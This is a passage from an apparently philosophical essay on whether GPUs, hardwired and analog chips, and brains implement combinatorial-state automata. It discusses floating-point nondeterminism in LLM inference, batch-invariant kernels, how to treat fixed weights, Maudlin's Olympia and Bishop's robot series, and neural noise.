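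The replies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, varied widely. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations. The length of its replies to the same problem had a standard deviation of 9,189 tokens on average. The paper's summary describes these as "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a difference of 9,000 tokens, which understates them. With 12 values, a standard deviation of 9.15 points means that the highest and lowest accuracies differ by at least 17.5 points, which is at least six of the 30 problems.

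On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points, but its output text differed on more than 90% of the problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Most of the changes in wording evidently had little effect on the number of correct answers, and accuracy on AIME swings widely partly because it has so few problems.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared A100, L40S and H100 GPUs with the batch limit set to 32. In BF16, 31% to 100% of the problems led to different texts on at least one pair of GPU types, depending on the model and the benchmark. On a single GPU type, the texts differed in up to 25% of the comparisons between repeated runs because the requests were batched differently. These percentages count different things, but they suggest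 that GPU type could matter more than load for a service that spreads its users over several types. Thinking Machines' conclusion about load is safer for a service with uniform hardware.

Some apparent differences between chips come from the prompt rather than the arithmetic. The standard prompt format for one of Cooper and colleagues' models includes the date, so runs on different days started from different texts. This alone caused disagreements of up to 37.6% until they kept the date the same across runs. A CSA can give different outputs for different inputs, so these disagreements don't count against a match.

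The order of addition can also depend on chance during setup. Some software times several versions of a kernel on the local GPU and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran one such search on all three types of GPU, it selected the same version on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. When they repeated the search on the same GPU, the selected version changed for 1 of the 9 shapes, because candidates with nearly equal speeds changed rank in the timings.

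Once the software has chosen its kernels, each GPU follows definite rules. The three types therefore implement three different CSAs, and we don't have to count any of them as faulty. Changing the number of chips also changes the CSA, because two GPUs group a unit's products differently than four do. If a service moves a conversation from an A100 to an H100 between messages, neither chip's CSA covers the whole conversation, but a larger CSA does if one of its components represents the type of machine.

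### Allowing several results

Instead of enlarging the state, we could let a rule permit more than one result. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) defines the possible ways to add n numbers. We choose any two numbers, replace them with their rounded sum, and repeat until one number is left. There are 3 ways to do this for three numbers and 18 for four. The rule could then permit every result that one of these ways produces:

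A system follows the rule if every state with these summands leads to a state whose value is one of the permitted results, regardless of how the system reached the first state.

The permitted results of adding 256, 1 and 1 are 256 and 258, and those of adding 256 and seven 1s are 256, 258, 260, 262 and 264. Permitting several results departs from Chalmers's definition, which allows only one successor state, but it keeps the strong conditional. A GPU with atomic adds and a server whose batch size changes would both pass. The same network could then run on many machines, and anyone who applies the test to noisy neurons may need a similar rule.

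But the set of permitted results has to include what real chips produce. In BF16, adding 256, 3 and 3 gives 262 or 264, depending on the order. BF16 numbers in this range are 2 apart. A fused unit that cut off everything below 2 would turn each 3 into a 2 and get 260, which isn't in the set. Real units keep some extra digits, but cutting off the digits after those can also give a sum outside the set. We could add fused sums to the set, with a suitable number of extra digits for each chip. But then the definition of the network would depend on a list of chips, and a new chip might not fit it.

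The set can also be too broad. The permitted sums of M, −M and 1 are 1 and 0, so a device that always returned 0 for them would pass. Because any permitted order is allowed for each sum separately, someone could also build a device that chose the orders to steer the reply. Each layer has thousands of sums, so these choices might influence the text considerably. Requiring one order for all the sums in a layer would limit the choices, but it would exclude the GPUs with atomic adds that the set was supposed to admit.

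A permitted set also doesn't specify how often each result occurs, so it would treat the 992 replies with "Queens, New York" and the 8 with "New York City" alike. We could attach probabilities to the permitted results, but these would depend on the server's load, and the network doesn't fix how likely each load is.

### Why a tolerance doesn't limit the text

Most of these machines would also count as approximate implementations, but that doesn't limit how far two replies can differ, because the order of addition, like the number format, can reverse a near tie between two tokens.

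Suppose token A's score is the sum of 4, 1/64 and 1/64, token B's score is 4, and the program picks B if the scores are equal. In BF16, A's score is either 4 or 4.03125, depending on the order of addition. Both are within 1% of the exact sum, but the program picks B if A's score is 4 and A if it is 4.03125. Two runs that add in different orders can therefore start the next pass with different texts. A tolerance limits the difference between a machine's result and the exact result for the same inputs, so it doesn't limit how far apart two runs can get once their inputs differ. Both runs can stay within the tolerance at every step even if one reply ends after 1,000 tokens and the other continues for 10,000.

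A smaller tolerance makes changed tokens rarer, but only a tolerance of zero rules them out. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest scores at 2.6 million positions. The gap was usually large, but it was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions and below 0.001 at about 1 in 10,000. The share of positions with a gap below a given size is roughly proportional to that size, so ten times more precision gives about a tenth as many changed tokens.

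Their figures allow a rough estimate for a whole reply. In BF16, moving to another type of GPU typically changed the gap by 0.063. About 0.6% of gaps are smaller than that, and half of the changes favour the second token, so about 0.3% of tokens would change. The chance of at least one change in 1,000 tokens is then 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95%. In FP32, the typical change between A100 and L40S was only 0.000018, which reduces the chance to about 0.1%. The chance rises with longer replies, and one changed token is enough to change the text that follows.

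### Fixing the order

The remaining remedy is to change the software. The batch-invariant kernels from Thinking Machines use the same configuration for matrix multiplication at every batch size. For attention, they fix the size of the segments instead of their number. A sum over 1,000 positions is always split into three segments of 256 and one of 232, whereas ordinary software might use four segments of 250, or a different number of segments, depending on how busy the GPU is.

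Batch invariance takes extra time. The matrix multiplications ran about 20% slower than with NVIDIA's library. On one GPU running Qwen3-8B, the standard version of vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds.

A fixed order can also help with training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's replies and another uses them to adjust its weights, and the two often do the arithmetic differently. In a Thinking Machines experiment, the model's reward collapsed partway through training unless the researchers corrected for this mismatch. When they made the two programs' results identical to the last bit, training went smoothly without the correction. The usual method treats both programs as running the same network, which was true here only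 after the programs used the same order of addition.

In 2026, Cooper and colleagues extended these methods with ReproFuse, a system that runs inside vLLM and fixes the order of addition across types of GPU as well as batch sizes. It stores weights in BF16 but multiplies and adds in FP32, and it avoids the matrix units because their sums differ between GPU generations. The order depends only on the matrices' dimensions. In tests on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs, the results of the matrix multiplications were identical to the last bit. The replies agreed on all three types in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, the replies to one problem differed because ReproFuse doesn't fix the order of addition in an attention kernel used on the H100.

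ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier method from Yuan and colleagues. LayerCast also stores weights in 16 bits and computes in FP32, but it leaves the order of addition to NVIDIA's library. LayerCast made differences between GPUs rare, but up to 0.51% of problems still led to different texts in Cooper and colleagues' tests.

Another system from 2026, LLM-42, generates text with fast kernels and regularly checks it against a slower run with a fixed order. If the two disagree, it goes back and replaces the text. According to Cooper and colleagues, only requests that need repeatable answers require the extra work, but the method works only within one type of GPU. Whether LLM-42 passes the combinatorial-state test depends on the level of detail at which the test is applied. The fast passes may break the fixed-order rules for the layers, but the text that survives the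 checks follows the rule for whole passes.

One could also make the order irrelevant, as *CertiSum* does with exact accumulation. The hardware or software adds all the terms in a store wide enough to hold the running sum exactly, and rounds only at the end. The sum of 256 and seven 1s then rounds to 264 in every order, on every machine that uses the same method and rounding rule. Order-independent methods are not new, but Xie, Gao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that industry rarely used them because they were so inefficient.

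If implementation required one of these fixes, most language-model services would implement no network, which seems too harsh. An ordinary server without atomic adds already follows exact rules once we take into account the batch size and the choice of kernels. Fixing the order makes those rules simpler and applicable to more machines. The permitted-set rule is more useful for describing what servers that add in different orders have in common, provided someone can justify which results belong in the set.

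## Are fixed weights states or wiring?

The example network's six weights never change during a forward pass. So far we have treated them as part of the rules, like the function max(0, …). We could instead make them components of the CSA, each with its own region. A GPU satisfies both descriptions, but some newer chips satisfy only one.

### Two automata for one network

If the weights belong to the rules, we keep the earlier CSA with its 137 conditionals. If they are components, w1 to w6, the rules become:

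h1′ = max(0, w1·x1 + w2·x2) if p = 1, and h1 if p = 2  
h2′ = max(0, w3·x1 + w4·x2) if p = 1, and h2 if p = 2  
y′ = y if p = 1, and w5·h1 + w6·h2 if p = 2  
w′ = w for each of the six weights

The phase p alternates as before. This version requires much more of the device, because the strong conditional covers every combination of values. If each weight can be any whole number from −8 to 7, the six weights have 16^6 = 16,777,216 possible settings, and the device must compute correctly with all of them. In one of these settings, w1 is 1 instead of 2. The inputs (2, 1) then give h1 = max(0, 2 − 1) = 1 and h2 = 1, so y is 0 instead of 2. A device that would still produce 2 with this setting fails the test, even if nobody ever changes its weights.

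With these weights, h1 and h2 can reach 42, and y can range from −672 to 588. If we allow every whole number in those ranges, the number of conditionals rises from 137 to 482,981. Nearly all of them are for y, which now depends on two activations and two weights.

If the weights are components of the state, a trained network and the same network with random weights are one automaton in two different states. That is awkward for the thesis that implementing some automata is enough for a mind, because the untrained network would qualify whenever the trained one did. Anyone who thinks training matters to having a mind has to put the weights into the rules or say that a mind also depends on the automaton's state.

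### Why a GPU satisfies both

A GPU normally reads the weights from memory. If someone overwrites the 2 with a 1, the same kernel computes y = 0. Engineers rely on this whenever they load a new version of a model. Qwen3-8B has some 8 billion weights, and if each takes 16 bits, the number of possible settings has nearly 40 billion digits. Almost all of these settings would presumably produce gibberish, but the GPU would do the arithmetic correctly. (Weights in a block format are an exception, since they share a scale and can't vary independently.)

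The GPU less clearly satisfies the version with fixed weights. If someone overwrites the 2, the inputs (2, 1) no longer lead to h1 = 3, although the rule requires them to. Two-stage implementation solves this problem if the decoding rule covers only states where memory contains the right six weights. All combinations of p, h1, h2 and y still decode, so this restriction doesn't reduce the test to a trace.

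Some programs store some weights as data and build others into their instructions. The three-register program loads the first layer's weights from memory but computes the second layer with a subtraction, so only the choice of instruction sets the weights 1 and −1. Changing either would mean rewriting the program. Since the program is also in memory, even this "wiring" is part of the state of the chip's register-level CSA.

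### Weights in metal

A dedicated circuit can multiply by a weight without storing it. Doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left, as when 10 (2) becomes 100 (4), so a circuit can double x1 by connecting each of its wires one place further to the left. To change the weight from 2 to 3, we would have to build in an adder. Because no part of the circuit contains the weight, it can implement the CSA with fixed weights but not the one with weights as components.

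The company Taalas has built a broadly similar chip, the HC1, for a whole language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic, the company's chief executive, describes it as "largely hard-wired". According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), the weights are in mask ROM, memory whose contents are fixed when the chip is made, while the keys and values of a conversation are in ordinary rewritable memory. Bajic says that a single transistor stores a weight and performs its multiplication, but he keeps the method secret.

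The chip can't run any other model (heise online, *AI inference cast in silicon*). A new model requires changing two of the chip's metal layers, which takes about two months. AMD has since bought Taalas and plans to use its chips alongside GPUs (*AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas*, 2026).

Recutting the HC1's metal to change a weight should not count as a change of state. Someone could argue that it does, and that the weights are therefore states, because the chip might well compute with the new weight and the strong conditional applies however a system got into its state. But then replacing an adder with a subtractor would also count as a change of state, and nothing would be left to call wiring.

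The HC1 does keep some adjustable numbers in rewritable memory. They form low-rank adapters, which are small corrections to a model's weights. For the example's first layer, an adapter could consist of two short lists, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The chip multiplies the inputs (2, 1) by the first list and adds the products, which gives 2. It multiplies this 2 by the second list and adds the results, −2 and 0, to the sums for h1 and h2. The sum for h1 falls from 3 to 1, as if w1 were 1. However, one pair of lists can't make some changes, such as reducing the weights 2 and 3 by 1 each while leaving the other two alone. A chip like this implements a mixed CSA, with the hard-wired weights in the rules and the adapter's numbers as components.

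The usual versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the HC1 and on a GPU perform different computations, mainly because of rounding. The HC1 uses 3-bit and 6-bit weights, and Bajic acknowledges some loss of quality compared with GPUs. If a GPU loaded the same coarse weights and rounded and added in the same way, both chips would implement the same layer-by-layer CSA with fixed weights. Only the GPU would also implement the CSA with weights as components. The fixed-weight CSA seems the right one to compare when the question is about Llama 3.1 8B in particular, because a model with completely different weights wouldn't be Llama 3.1 8B.

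### Weights as conductances

Analog chips can store a weight as the conductance of a small device, which measures how easily current flows through it. The current equals the conductance times the voltage, and currents that meet on one wire add up. Suppose the inputs (2, 1) are voltages of 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and the weights 2 and −1 are conductances of 20 and 10 microsiemens. The currents are 4 and 1 microamperes. The device for the negative weight is on a separate wire, and a circuit subtracts its current from the other, leaving 3 microamperes. A converter turns this into a digital number.

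On many such chips, engineers can reset the conductances with voltage pulses, so the weights are states. But the conductances tend to drift. If the 20 drifts to 19, the total falls to 2.8, which the converter can still round to 3. In that case, a range of conductances counts as the weight 2, just as a range of voltages counts as a 1.

Rounding works less well for long sums. If each of 4,096 products is off by 0.001 in the same direction, the sum is off by about 4, and rounding to the nearest whole number doesn't correct it. So an analog chip can run the same computation as a GPU when its errors are small enough for the converter to remove. Otherwise it only approximates the network and needs a tolerance.

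### What a weight does and a dial does not

A weight can have a causal role even if it stays at 2 before, during and after a pass. While a cyclist stays in one gear, the gear ratio is constant, but it determines how far the bicycle moves with each turn of the pedals. Similarly, w1 determines how strongly h1 responds to x1. We usually think of causes as events, but Chalmers's definition requires the whole earlier state to cause the next one, whether or not every part of that state has changed.

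Like a fixed weight, the dial in Chalmers's repaired version of Putnam's argument doesn't change. Its only function is to stay where someone set it. If a weight is just another dial, it's hard to see why it should count for more than the dial does.

Changing the dial and changing a weight have different effects. If we turn the dial from 1 to 2, the clock passes through the same physical states as before. Only the labels change, because someone has assigned different automaton states to [clock, 1] and [clock, 2]. If we change w1 from 2 to 1, the memory cell for y ends up with a 0 instead of a 2, and we read that cell the same way both times.

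The distinct-region condition prevents the dial from representing a weight. Suppose the dial's positions represent w1, and the clock is the region for h1. With the inputs (2, 1), h1 should be 3 if w1 is 2 and 1 if w1 is 1. But the clock is in the same physical state in both cases, and since the value of h1 must depend on the clock alone, h1 has the same value in both. One of the two conditionals therefore fails.

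Chalmers considered requiring every state to be causally relevant to what the system does, which would exclude dials more directly. He worried about automata that perform complex calculations but always output zero, since nothing in the calculation would affect the output. The example network has this problem if w5 and w6 are both 0, because y is then always 0. But the first-layer weights still affect h1 and h2, so it would be better to require effects on other components than effects on the output.

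### Parts that are idle on one run

Even a real weight can have no effect on the output of a particular run. The inputs (3, 1) give h1 = 5 and h2 = 0, so y is 5 whatever w6 is. A unit with zero activation, such as h2 here, is inactive in the network, but the GPU's circuits may still be active, because an ordinary kernel reads w6 and multiplies it by zero.

In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the hardware's stored content does go unused for any one token. Some layers contain many alternative groups of units, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The GPU doesn't need to read the weights of the others. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the model that gave two answers about Feynman's birthplace, has about 235 billion weights and uses about 22 billion for each token, as its name indicates, so about nine-tenths of its weights have no effect each time.

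Suppose the example network is expert A, and we add an expert B that computes 1·x1 + 1·x2. The router picks A if x1 is at least as large as x2, and B otherwise. The inputs (2, 1) go to A, which produces 2. If we first overwrite B's weights with zeros, the run for (2, 1) is the same, but the inputs (1, 2) produce 0 instead of 3.

If B's weights are part of the rules, erasing them means the chip no longer implements the CSA. If they are components, it still does, because all zeros is a permitted setting. If we cut the wires to B's memory, the chip would implement neither version, again without any effect on the run for (2, 1). What the chip implements can therefore change while the run stays the same, which is harmless if we only want to know what the chip implements but a serious problem for anyone who thinks that implementing a CSA is what gives a system its experiences.

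### Maudlin's Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that disabling an inactive part can't alter an experience. He assumes that what someone experiences at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time. A computational theory adds that running a certain program on certain data is enough for a certain experience, such as a toothache, and that nothing has experiences without performing some nontrivial computation. Maudlin designs a machine to show that his assumption and these two claims can't all be true.

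He starts with Klara, a clockwork Turing machine whose tape is a row of water troughs. A full trough represents a 1 and an empty one represents a 0. Suppose that running Klara's program on one particular tape is enough to produce a toothache. We write down which troughs the machine visits on that run and what it does to each, then rearrange the troughs in the order of the visits. If the machine visits a trough twice, we put another trough at the second place in the order and connect the two with a pipe.

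A second machine, Olympia, can do the same work with an arm that moves along the row once, filling and emptying troughs as it goes. The arm moves the same way whatever the troughs contain, so on its own it performs no interesting computation.

Maudlin gives Olympia the missing responses by putting a float in each trough and connecting it by a chain to a spare copy of Klara. A wooden block between the gears holds each copy in the state Klara would have reached at that trough. If the water level is not what the original run requires, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy takes over from the arm. Olympia now follows Klara's program for every tape, but on the original tape no float moves and all the copies stand still.

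Finally, we hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy so that it doesn't touch them. If a float moved now, the copy would start and immediately jam, so Olympia no longer runs the program. According to the computational theory, she has a toothache only when the pieces of metal are absent, although the arm moves in exactly the same way with or without them and nothing else happens. In another version, the chains slowly rust. The toothache would have to stop when they became too weak to pull out a block, even though nothing ever pulls them.

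Olympia needs only about one copy of Klara for each step of the run, so we can't dismiss it as impossibly large, the way Chalmers dismisses the copying device. A similar machine for a 500-token reply from Qwen3-8B would need roughly 19,000 copies at the layer grain. Chalmers suggests requiring one uniform mechanism behind each transition, which might exclude Olympia, since the arm carries out some steps and a copy carries out others. But the chip with two experts is an ordinary machine, and cutting the wires to its idle expert raises the same question on a smaller scale.

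### Bishop's series of robots

A defender of the computational theory could answer that a chip without expert B implements a slightly simpler CSA, which may be enough for the same experience. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, blocks this answer by removing more parts until almost nothing is left.

He imagines a robot, R1, that looks at an unchanging red square and repeatedly reports its colour. Its program meets Chalmers's standard, and we suppose it gives the robot a vivid experience of red. At each point where the program could branch, we delete a sequence of states that this run doesn't enter. In the example network, one pass with the inputs (2, 1) uses only 8 of the 137 conditionals, and we could remove the other 129 one at a time. The robot that remains after all the deletions, R2, can go through only one sequence of states, and Putnam's method can find such a sequence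 in a rock.

Every robot in the series gives the same reports. If R1 has the experience and R2 doesn't, some deletion must have dimmed or ended it, although the robot never entered the deleted states. Bishop finds this implausible. He concludes that if R1's program gives it experiences, rocks have experiences too, and that functionalism therefore fails. Klein's *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* connects Maudlin's argument with "exploding implementation" arguments, such as Putnam's about the rock.

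Chalmers objected that R1 responds to its input, while R2 only runs through a fixed sequence. Bishop replies by imagining that the link between R1's camera and its image memory breaks, leaving the image of a red square in the memory. R1 now reports red whatever is in front of it, but its program receives the same data as before, so its experience should be the same. Bishop concludes that losing sensitivity to the input does not in itself change R1's experience.

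But the broken link removes less of R1's sensitivity to input than Bishop's argument requires. If someone wrote a green square into the image memory, R1 would report green, but R2 would still report red. Chalmers makes a similar point about people who are blind, deaf and paralysed. They no longer respond to light and sound, but they would respond to stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex, so we can treat that stimulation as their input. The fault in R1 likewise moves the input from the camera to the image memory and leaves the strong conditionals inside the program intact.

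### What a defender can say

In a note to the 1996 paper, Chalmers says that Maudlin's argument deserves a detailed treatment, but he doesn't give one. He insists that the conditionals are part of what makes something a computation, and that cognition requires the ability to function in more than one way. A videotape of someone's life goes through the right sequence but lacks this ability.

A defender could therefore reject Maudlin's assumption and say that experience depends on the whole physical state at the time, including the parts that aren't moving. That isn't mysterious, since the pieces of metal between the gears are as physical as the arm. Maudlin answers that something that touches nothing still shouldn't be able to end a toothache. He adds that computationalists rely on similar intuitions when they say that replacing neurons with silicon wouldn't affect the mind. Chalmers's version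 of the silicon argument avoids this charge because his circuit preserves what the neuron would have done in other circumstances, whereas the pieces of metal don't. Chalmers's position is consistent, but he still has to accept that rust on an unused chain could end a pain.

Bishop's series threatens this defender less. Experience could fade as the deletions accumulate, while the reports stay the same. Chalmers thinks it absurd that a working mind could be so wrong about its own experience. But by the end of the series there may be no working mind left to be wrong, just as a recording that plays "I see red" isn't mistaken about what it sees.

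*Conscious Computations* objects that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations. This suggests that experience might depend on the computation performed on a given run, which the pieces of metal don't change. But this view needs a way to distinguish that computation from a mere trace without using the conditionals. Otherwise, a strip of film showing 3, 1 and 2 would perform the same computation as the network.

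Maudlin's and Bishop's arguments, like the objections to shared processors, count only against the thesis of computational sufficiency. None of them casts doubt on whether a GPU implements a network. Maudlin's argument even depends on a strict standard of implementation, because the pieces of metal matter only if they stop Olympia from running the program.

Maudlin also allows that computation may be necessary for a mind, provided that the physical activity itself supports the conditionals. A GPU meets this condition much better than Olympia does. The multipliers that turn the inputs (2, 1) into h1 = 3 would turn (3, 1) into h1 = 5, without a spare machine having to take over. Experts that the router leaves out don't meet the condition, because their weights aren't used in the arithmetic for that token.

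## Do brains pass the same test?

Chalmers's argument for the thesis of computational sufficiency depends on brains passing the combinatorial-state test, because if brains implement no CSA that matters to the mind, there is none for a machine to share with them. Brains are also a check on the test, since it would be odd to fail a GPU by a standard that brains can't meet either.

### What are a brain's components?

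The obvious choice is to give each neuron one component, with the value 1 while it fires and 0 otherwise. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and each occasionally fires a spike, a voltage pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels to other neurons. Even this simple CSA would be impossible to check case by case, because a neuron with 7,000 inputs, each on or off, needs 2^7000 conditionals, or about 10^2107, whereas h1 needs 16.

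Real neurons don't follow such rules, because the rules treat all silent neurons alike. The same input can make a silent neuron fire if its voltage is just below the firing threshold, but not if it is far below. A workable CSA therefore has to include each neuron's voltage.

The combinatorial state probably also has to include the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. When a spike arrives, a synapse can release a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage. A single number for each synapse's strength, like a weight in an artificial network, would leave out how much neurotransmitter the synapse has ready to release.

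We could divide the neurons further. Dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's inputs, can respond more strongly to two inputs on one branch than to the same inputs on separate branches. A rule that only adds up the inputs misses this difference. A CSA that treats each stretch of dendrite as a component captures it, but averages over the ion channels, the proteins that let charged atoms through the membrane. A CSA with a component for every channel would still leave out the chemistry that makes and replaces them.

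Nobody has written down the rules for any of these CSAs. Researchers have mapped the connections in a whole fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but a wiring diagram doesn't determine any component's next value. Having only the diagram is like knowing that x1 and x2 lead to h1 without knowing the weights or the function max(0, …). Chalmers expects that the right description of a brain may be very fine-grained and vary a lot between people. For an artificial network, the program and the weights supply every rule.

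Researchers therefore have to work out a brain's rules by observing it. Unlike Putnam, who chose the labels afterwards, they can decide in advance what to measure, such as a cell's voltage, and then check whether their rules predict responses to inputs they haven't tried yet.

### Do they have their own regions?

Neurons do well on the distinct-region condition. Each neuron has its own membrane, and most neurons last for decades. We can find a particular neuron's state tomorrow by going back to the same cell, without following a pointer.

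Neurons' voltages are less separate than the cells themselves. A neuron's voltage is the difference between the inside of the cell and the fluid just outside it, and neighbouring cells share that fluid. If two neighbours are at −65 millivolts inside and the fluid between them is at 0, both have a voltage of −65. If the activity of other cells lowers the fluid to −1 and the insides stay the same, both voltages change to −64. Electric fields can affect many cells at once this way. The regions of the two voltages overlap in the fluid, just as numbers in a block format overlap in their shared scale. We can fix this the same way, by treating the inside and outside potentials as separate components.

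Some chemical signals spread widely too. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth gives the example of nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal and which diffuses freely across cell membranes. Dopamine and noradrenaline also act over large areas. Godfrey-Smith quotes Ned Block on gap junctions, direct connections that let many kinds of molecules flow between neurons.

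We could include nitric oxide by dividing the brain into tiny compartments and adding a rule for how the gas spreads between them. The gas also enters neurons, so its concentration and the cell's voltage can both belong to the same region. Under a strict reading of the distinct-region condition, we would have to combine them into one component whose value is a pair of numbers, which is clumsy but possible. Diffusing chemicals are a greater problem for a CSA that omits them, because two brains with the same spikes and synapses but different amounts of nitric oxide could later behave differently.

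A neuron's function can also change while the neuron stays in place, which neuroscientists call representational drift. Many cells in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, fire mainly when an animal is in a particular place. When researchers followed thousands of these cells for weeks in mice that kept returning to the same surroundings, only about 15% to 25% of the active cells were the same on any two days. Drift is no problem for a CSA with a component for each neuron, but if a component stands for "the mouse is in this corner", we would lose track of its region, much as we lose track of h1 when software moves it in memory.

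These higher-level components may overlap even at a single moment. Chalmers notes that in many artificial networks a pattern across many units carries the meaning, while the individual units may have none, and brains may work similarly. Suppose neurons A, B and C each fire up to 10 times in some short period, and one component is the total for A and B while another is the total for B and C. The first can't be 0 while the second is 20, because B would have to fire both 0 and 10 times. A CSA with these two components still has a rule for that combination, so the neurons can't implement it. The distinct-region condition favours brains at the level of neurons but not necessarily at the level of what the neurons represent.

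### Continuous voltages and no common clock

In a chip, gates drive each voltage towards one of two ranges, and the clock provides a physical reason to read the voltages at particular moments. Neurons have no common clock. Their spikes are roughly all-or-nothing, but a spike can occur at any time, and the voltage between spikes varies continuously.

We could divide time into steps of one millisecond. Spikes at 0.1 and 0.9 milliseconds would then count as simultaneous, while spikes at 0.9 and 1.1 would fall into different steps although they are closer together. Some cortical neurons are sensitive to whether inputs arrive within milliseconds of one another, so these timing errors could change what happens next. Shorter steps would make the errors smaller.

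Chalmers allows for an account without steps, in which differential equations specify how quickly each quantity changes. The strong conditional would then require the right rate of change in every state, however the system got there. He thinks whether to call this computation is mostly a question of terminology. But he doesn't think the mind requires a continuous account, because he finds it implausible that a mental process depends on the tenth decimal place of some voltage. Chaotic processes could amplify such a difference, but background noise would swamp it.

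A simple neuron shows how noise helps his argument. Suppose it fires when its voltage plus some noise exceeds −50 millivolts, and the noise is equally likely to be anything from −2 to 2 millivolts. At −50.9 the neuron fires 27.5% of the time, and at −50.1 it fires 47.5% of the time. If we grouped voltages into ranges one millivolt wide, these two would share a range but need different rules. With ranges 0.1 millivolts wide, the chances within a range would differ by at most 2.5 percentage points. Without noise, voltages of −50.001 and −49.999 would have opposite results, so a tiny rounding error could decide whether the neuron fired.

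Noise therefore lets a fine enough discrete CSA approximate the neuron's behaviour at each step, but not match it exactly. Over the 1,000 millisecond steps in a second, small errors in the probabilities might add up or distort how neurons vary together. Chalmers concludes that the simulation would produce behaviour the brain could have produced, but this requires the errors to stay harmless over time, which he doesn't prove. In his 1996 paper, he calls it "plausible but not obvious" that a discrete CSA can capture the organization on which the mind depends.

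Other philosophers doubt that the choice between continuous and discrete is the right one. According to Seth, Gualtiero Piccinini holds that neural computation involves both kinds of signal and depends more on its material than computation in artificial networks does. Stukelj, in a doctoral thesis, rejects the premise that brains compute with continuous signals, partly because it doesn't seem to fit how neuroscientists use the ideas of noise and miscomputation. This matters for the test because calling a spike a mistake implies that there was something the neuron was supposed to do, and brains don't come with a manual that specifies this, as chips do.

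### How reliable are the transitions?

A spike that reaches a synapse often has no effect on the next neuron. In measurements at single synapses in the hippocampus, the chance that a spike triggers transmitter release ranged from less than 10% to about 90%, and was below 30% at many synapses. Pairs of neurons often share several synapses, so a signal between them is less likely to fail altogether.

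Requiring a transition to be right in "most" situations gives an absurd result for unreliable synapses. If a synapse releases transmitter 30% of the time, the rule "never release" is right in 70% of cases, so the synapse would pass as a component that does nothing.

We need rules with probabilities instead, which Chalmers thinks we can get by making simple changes to the definition. One such rule could be:

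> Whenever the synapse is in this state, however it got there, an arriving spike causes it to release transmitter with probability 0.3.

This keeps the strong conditional but applies it to a probability rather than a single outcome. For a language model, we could avoid probabilities by treating the random number as an input, because the software stores that number before it chooses a token. A synapse stores no such number; its randomness comes from the motion of molecules inside it.

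Ion channels also open and close at random. This shifts a neuron's voltage slightly, so the same input can produce a spike at slightly different times, or sometimes no spike at all. The effect is larger in thin axons, the fibres that carry spikes away from a neuron. Models suggest that in axons less than 0.3 micrometres thick, a single sodium channel can set off a spike without any input. Many of the cortex's local connections are about this thin. Below about 0.1 micrometres, these spontaneous spikes would be so frequent that the axon would be useless for communication, and the thinnest axons biologists have found in any species are about that size.

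In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) studied the effect of one added spike. They recorded from inside neurons in the part of the rat cortex that processes whisker touch, and estimated how much one more input raises a neuron's chance of firing. From this estimate and the number of neurons a typical cell contacts, they concluded that one extra spike causes about 28 more in the neurons it reaches. Recordings from nearby cells also showed a detectable increase in firing. They calculated that this amplification makes voltages vary by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts in either direction, and that these variations carry no information.

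A CSA's rules can allow for such sensitivity. If neuron 5 fires when it otherwise wouldn't have, the rules may well require 28 other neurons to fire too. But random channel openings and synaptic failures keep adding and removing spikes, so no rule can specify exactly which neurons will fire a few steps later. London and colleagues infer that, to compute reliably, the brain must use either a rate code, in which the number of spikes matters but not their exact timing, or very large and fast changes in voltage. They rarely saw such changes, so they favour a rate code.

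The total activity of many neurons is also more reliable than the activity of one. When 100 neurons carry the same signal, adding them up makes the signal 100 times larger but independent noise only 10 times larger. A CSA whose components are these totals could be more predictable than one whose components are single spikes. But neurons that contribute to several totals would violate the distinct-region condition, like neuron B above.

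Some other results make brains look less noisy. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, simulated a small piece of rat cortex. Random transmitter release quickly made its activity diverge from one run to the next, but even weak input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, could briefly overcome this and produce spikes at reliable times. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* reports that more than 70% of spikes during a whisker task were closely tied to the moment of touch, and that the number of spikes varied little more than the theoretical minimum. In recordings from the cortex of behaving monkeys, by contrast, spike counts vary widely between trials.

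Irregular activity needn't be random either. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* describes a model whose output neurons follow deterministic rules, yet their spikes look random and change timing from trial to trial. Part of what looks like noise in a brain may likewise come from unmeasured state. A finer CSA could account for that part, though not for the random motion of molecules.

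### Weights that change in use

A GPU keeps a network's weights constant during a forward pass, but many synapses change within milliseconds of being active. If each spike used half of a synapse's available transmitter and none was replaced between spikes, three successive spikes would have effects in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. Other synapses briefly become stronger. Longer-lasting changes can begin within minutes, and over days some synapses disappear and new ones grow. Ion channels also retain traces of earlier activity for several hundred milliseconds.

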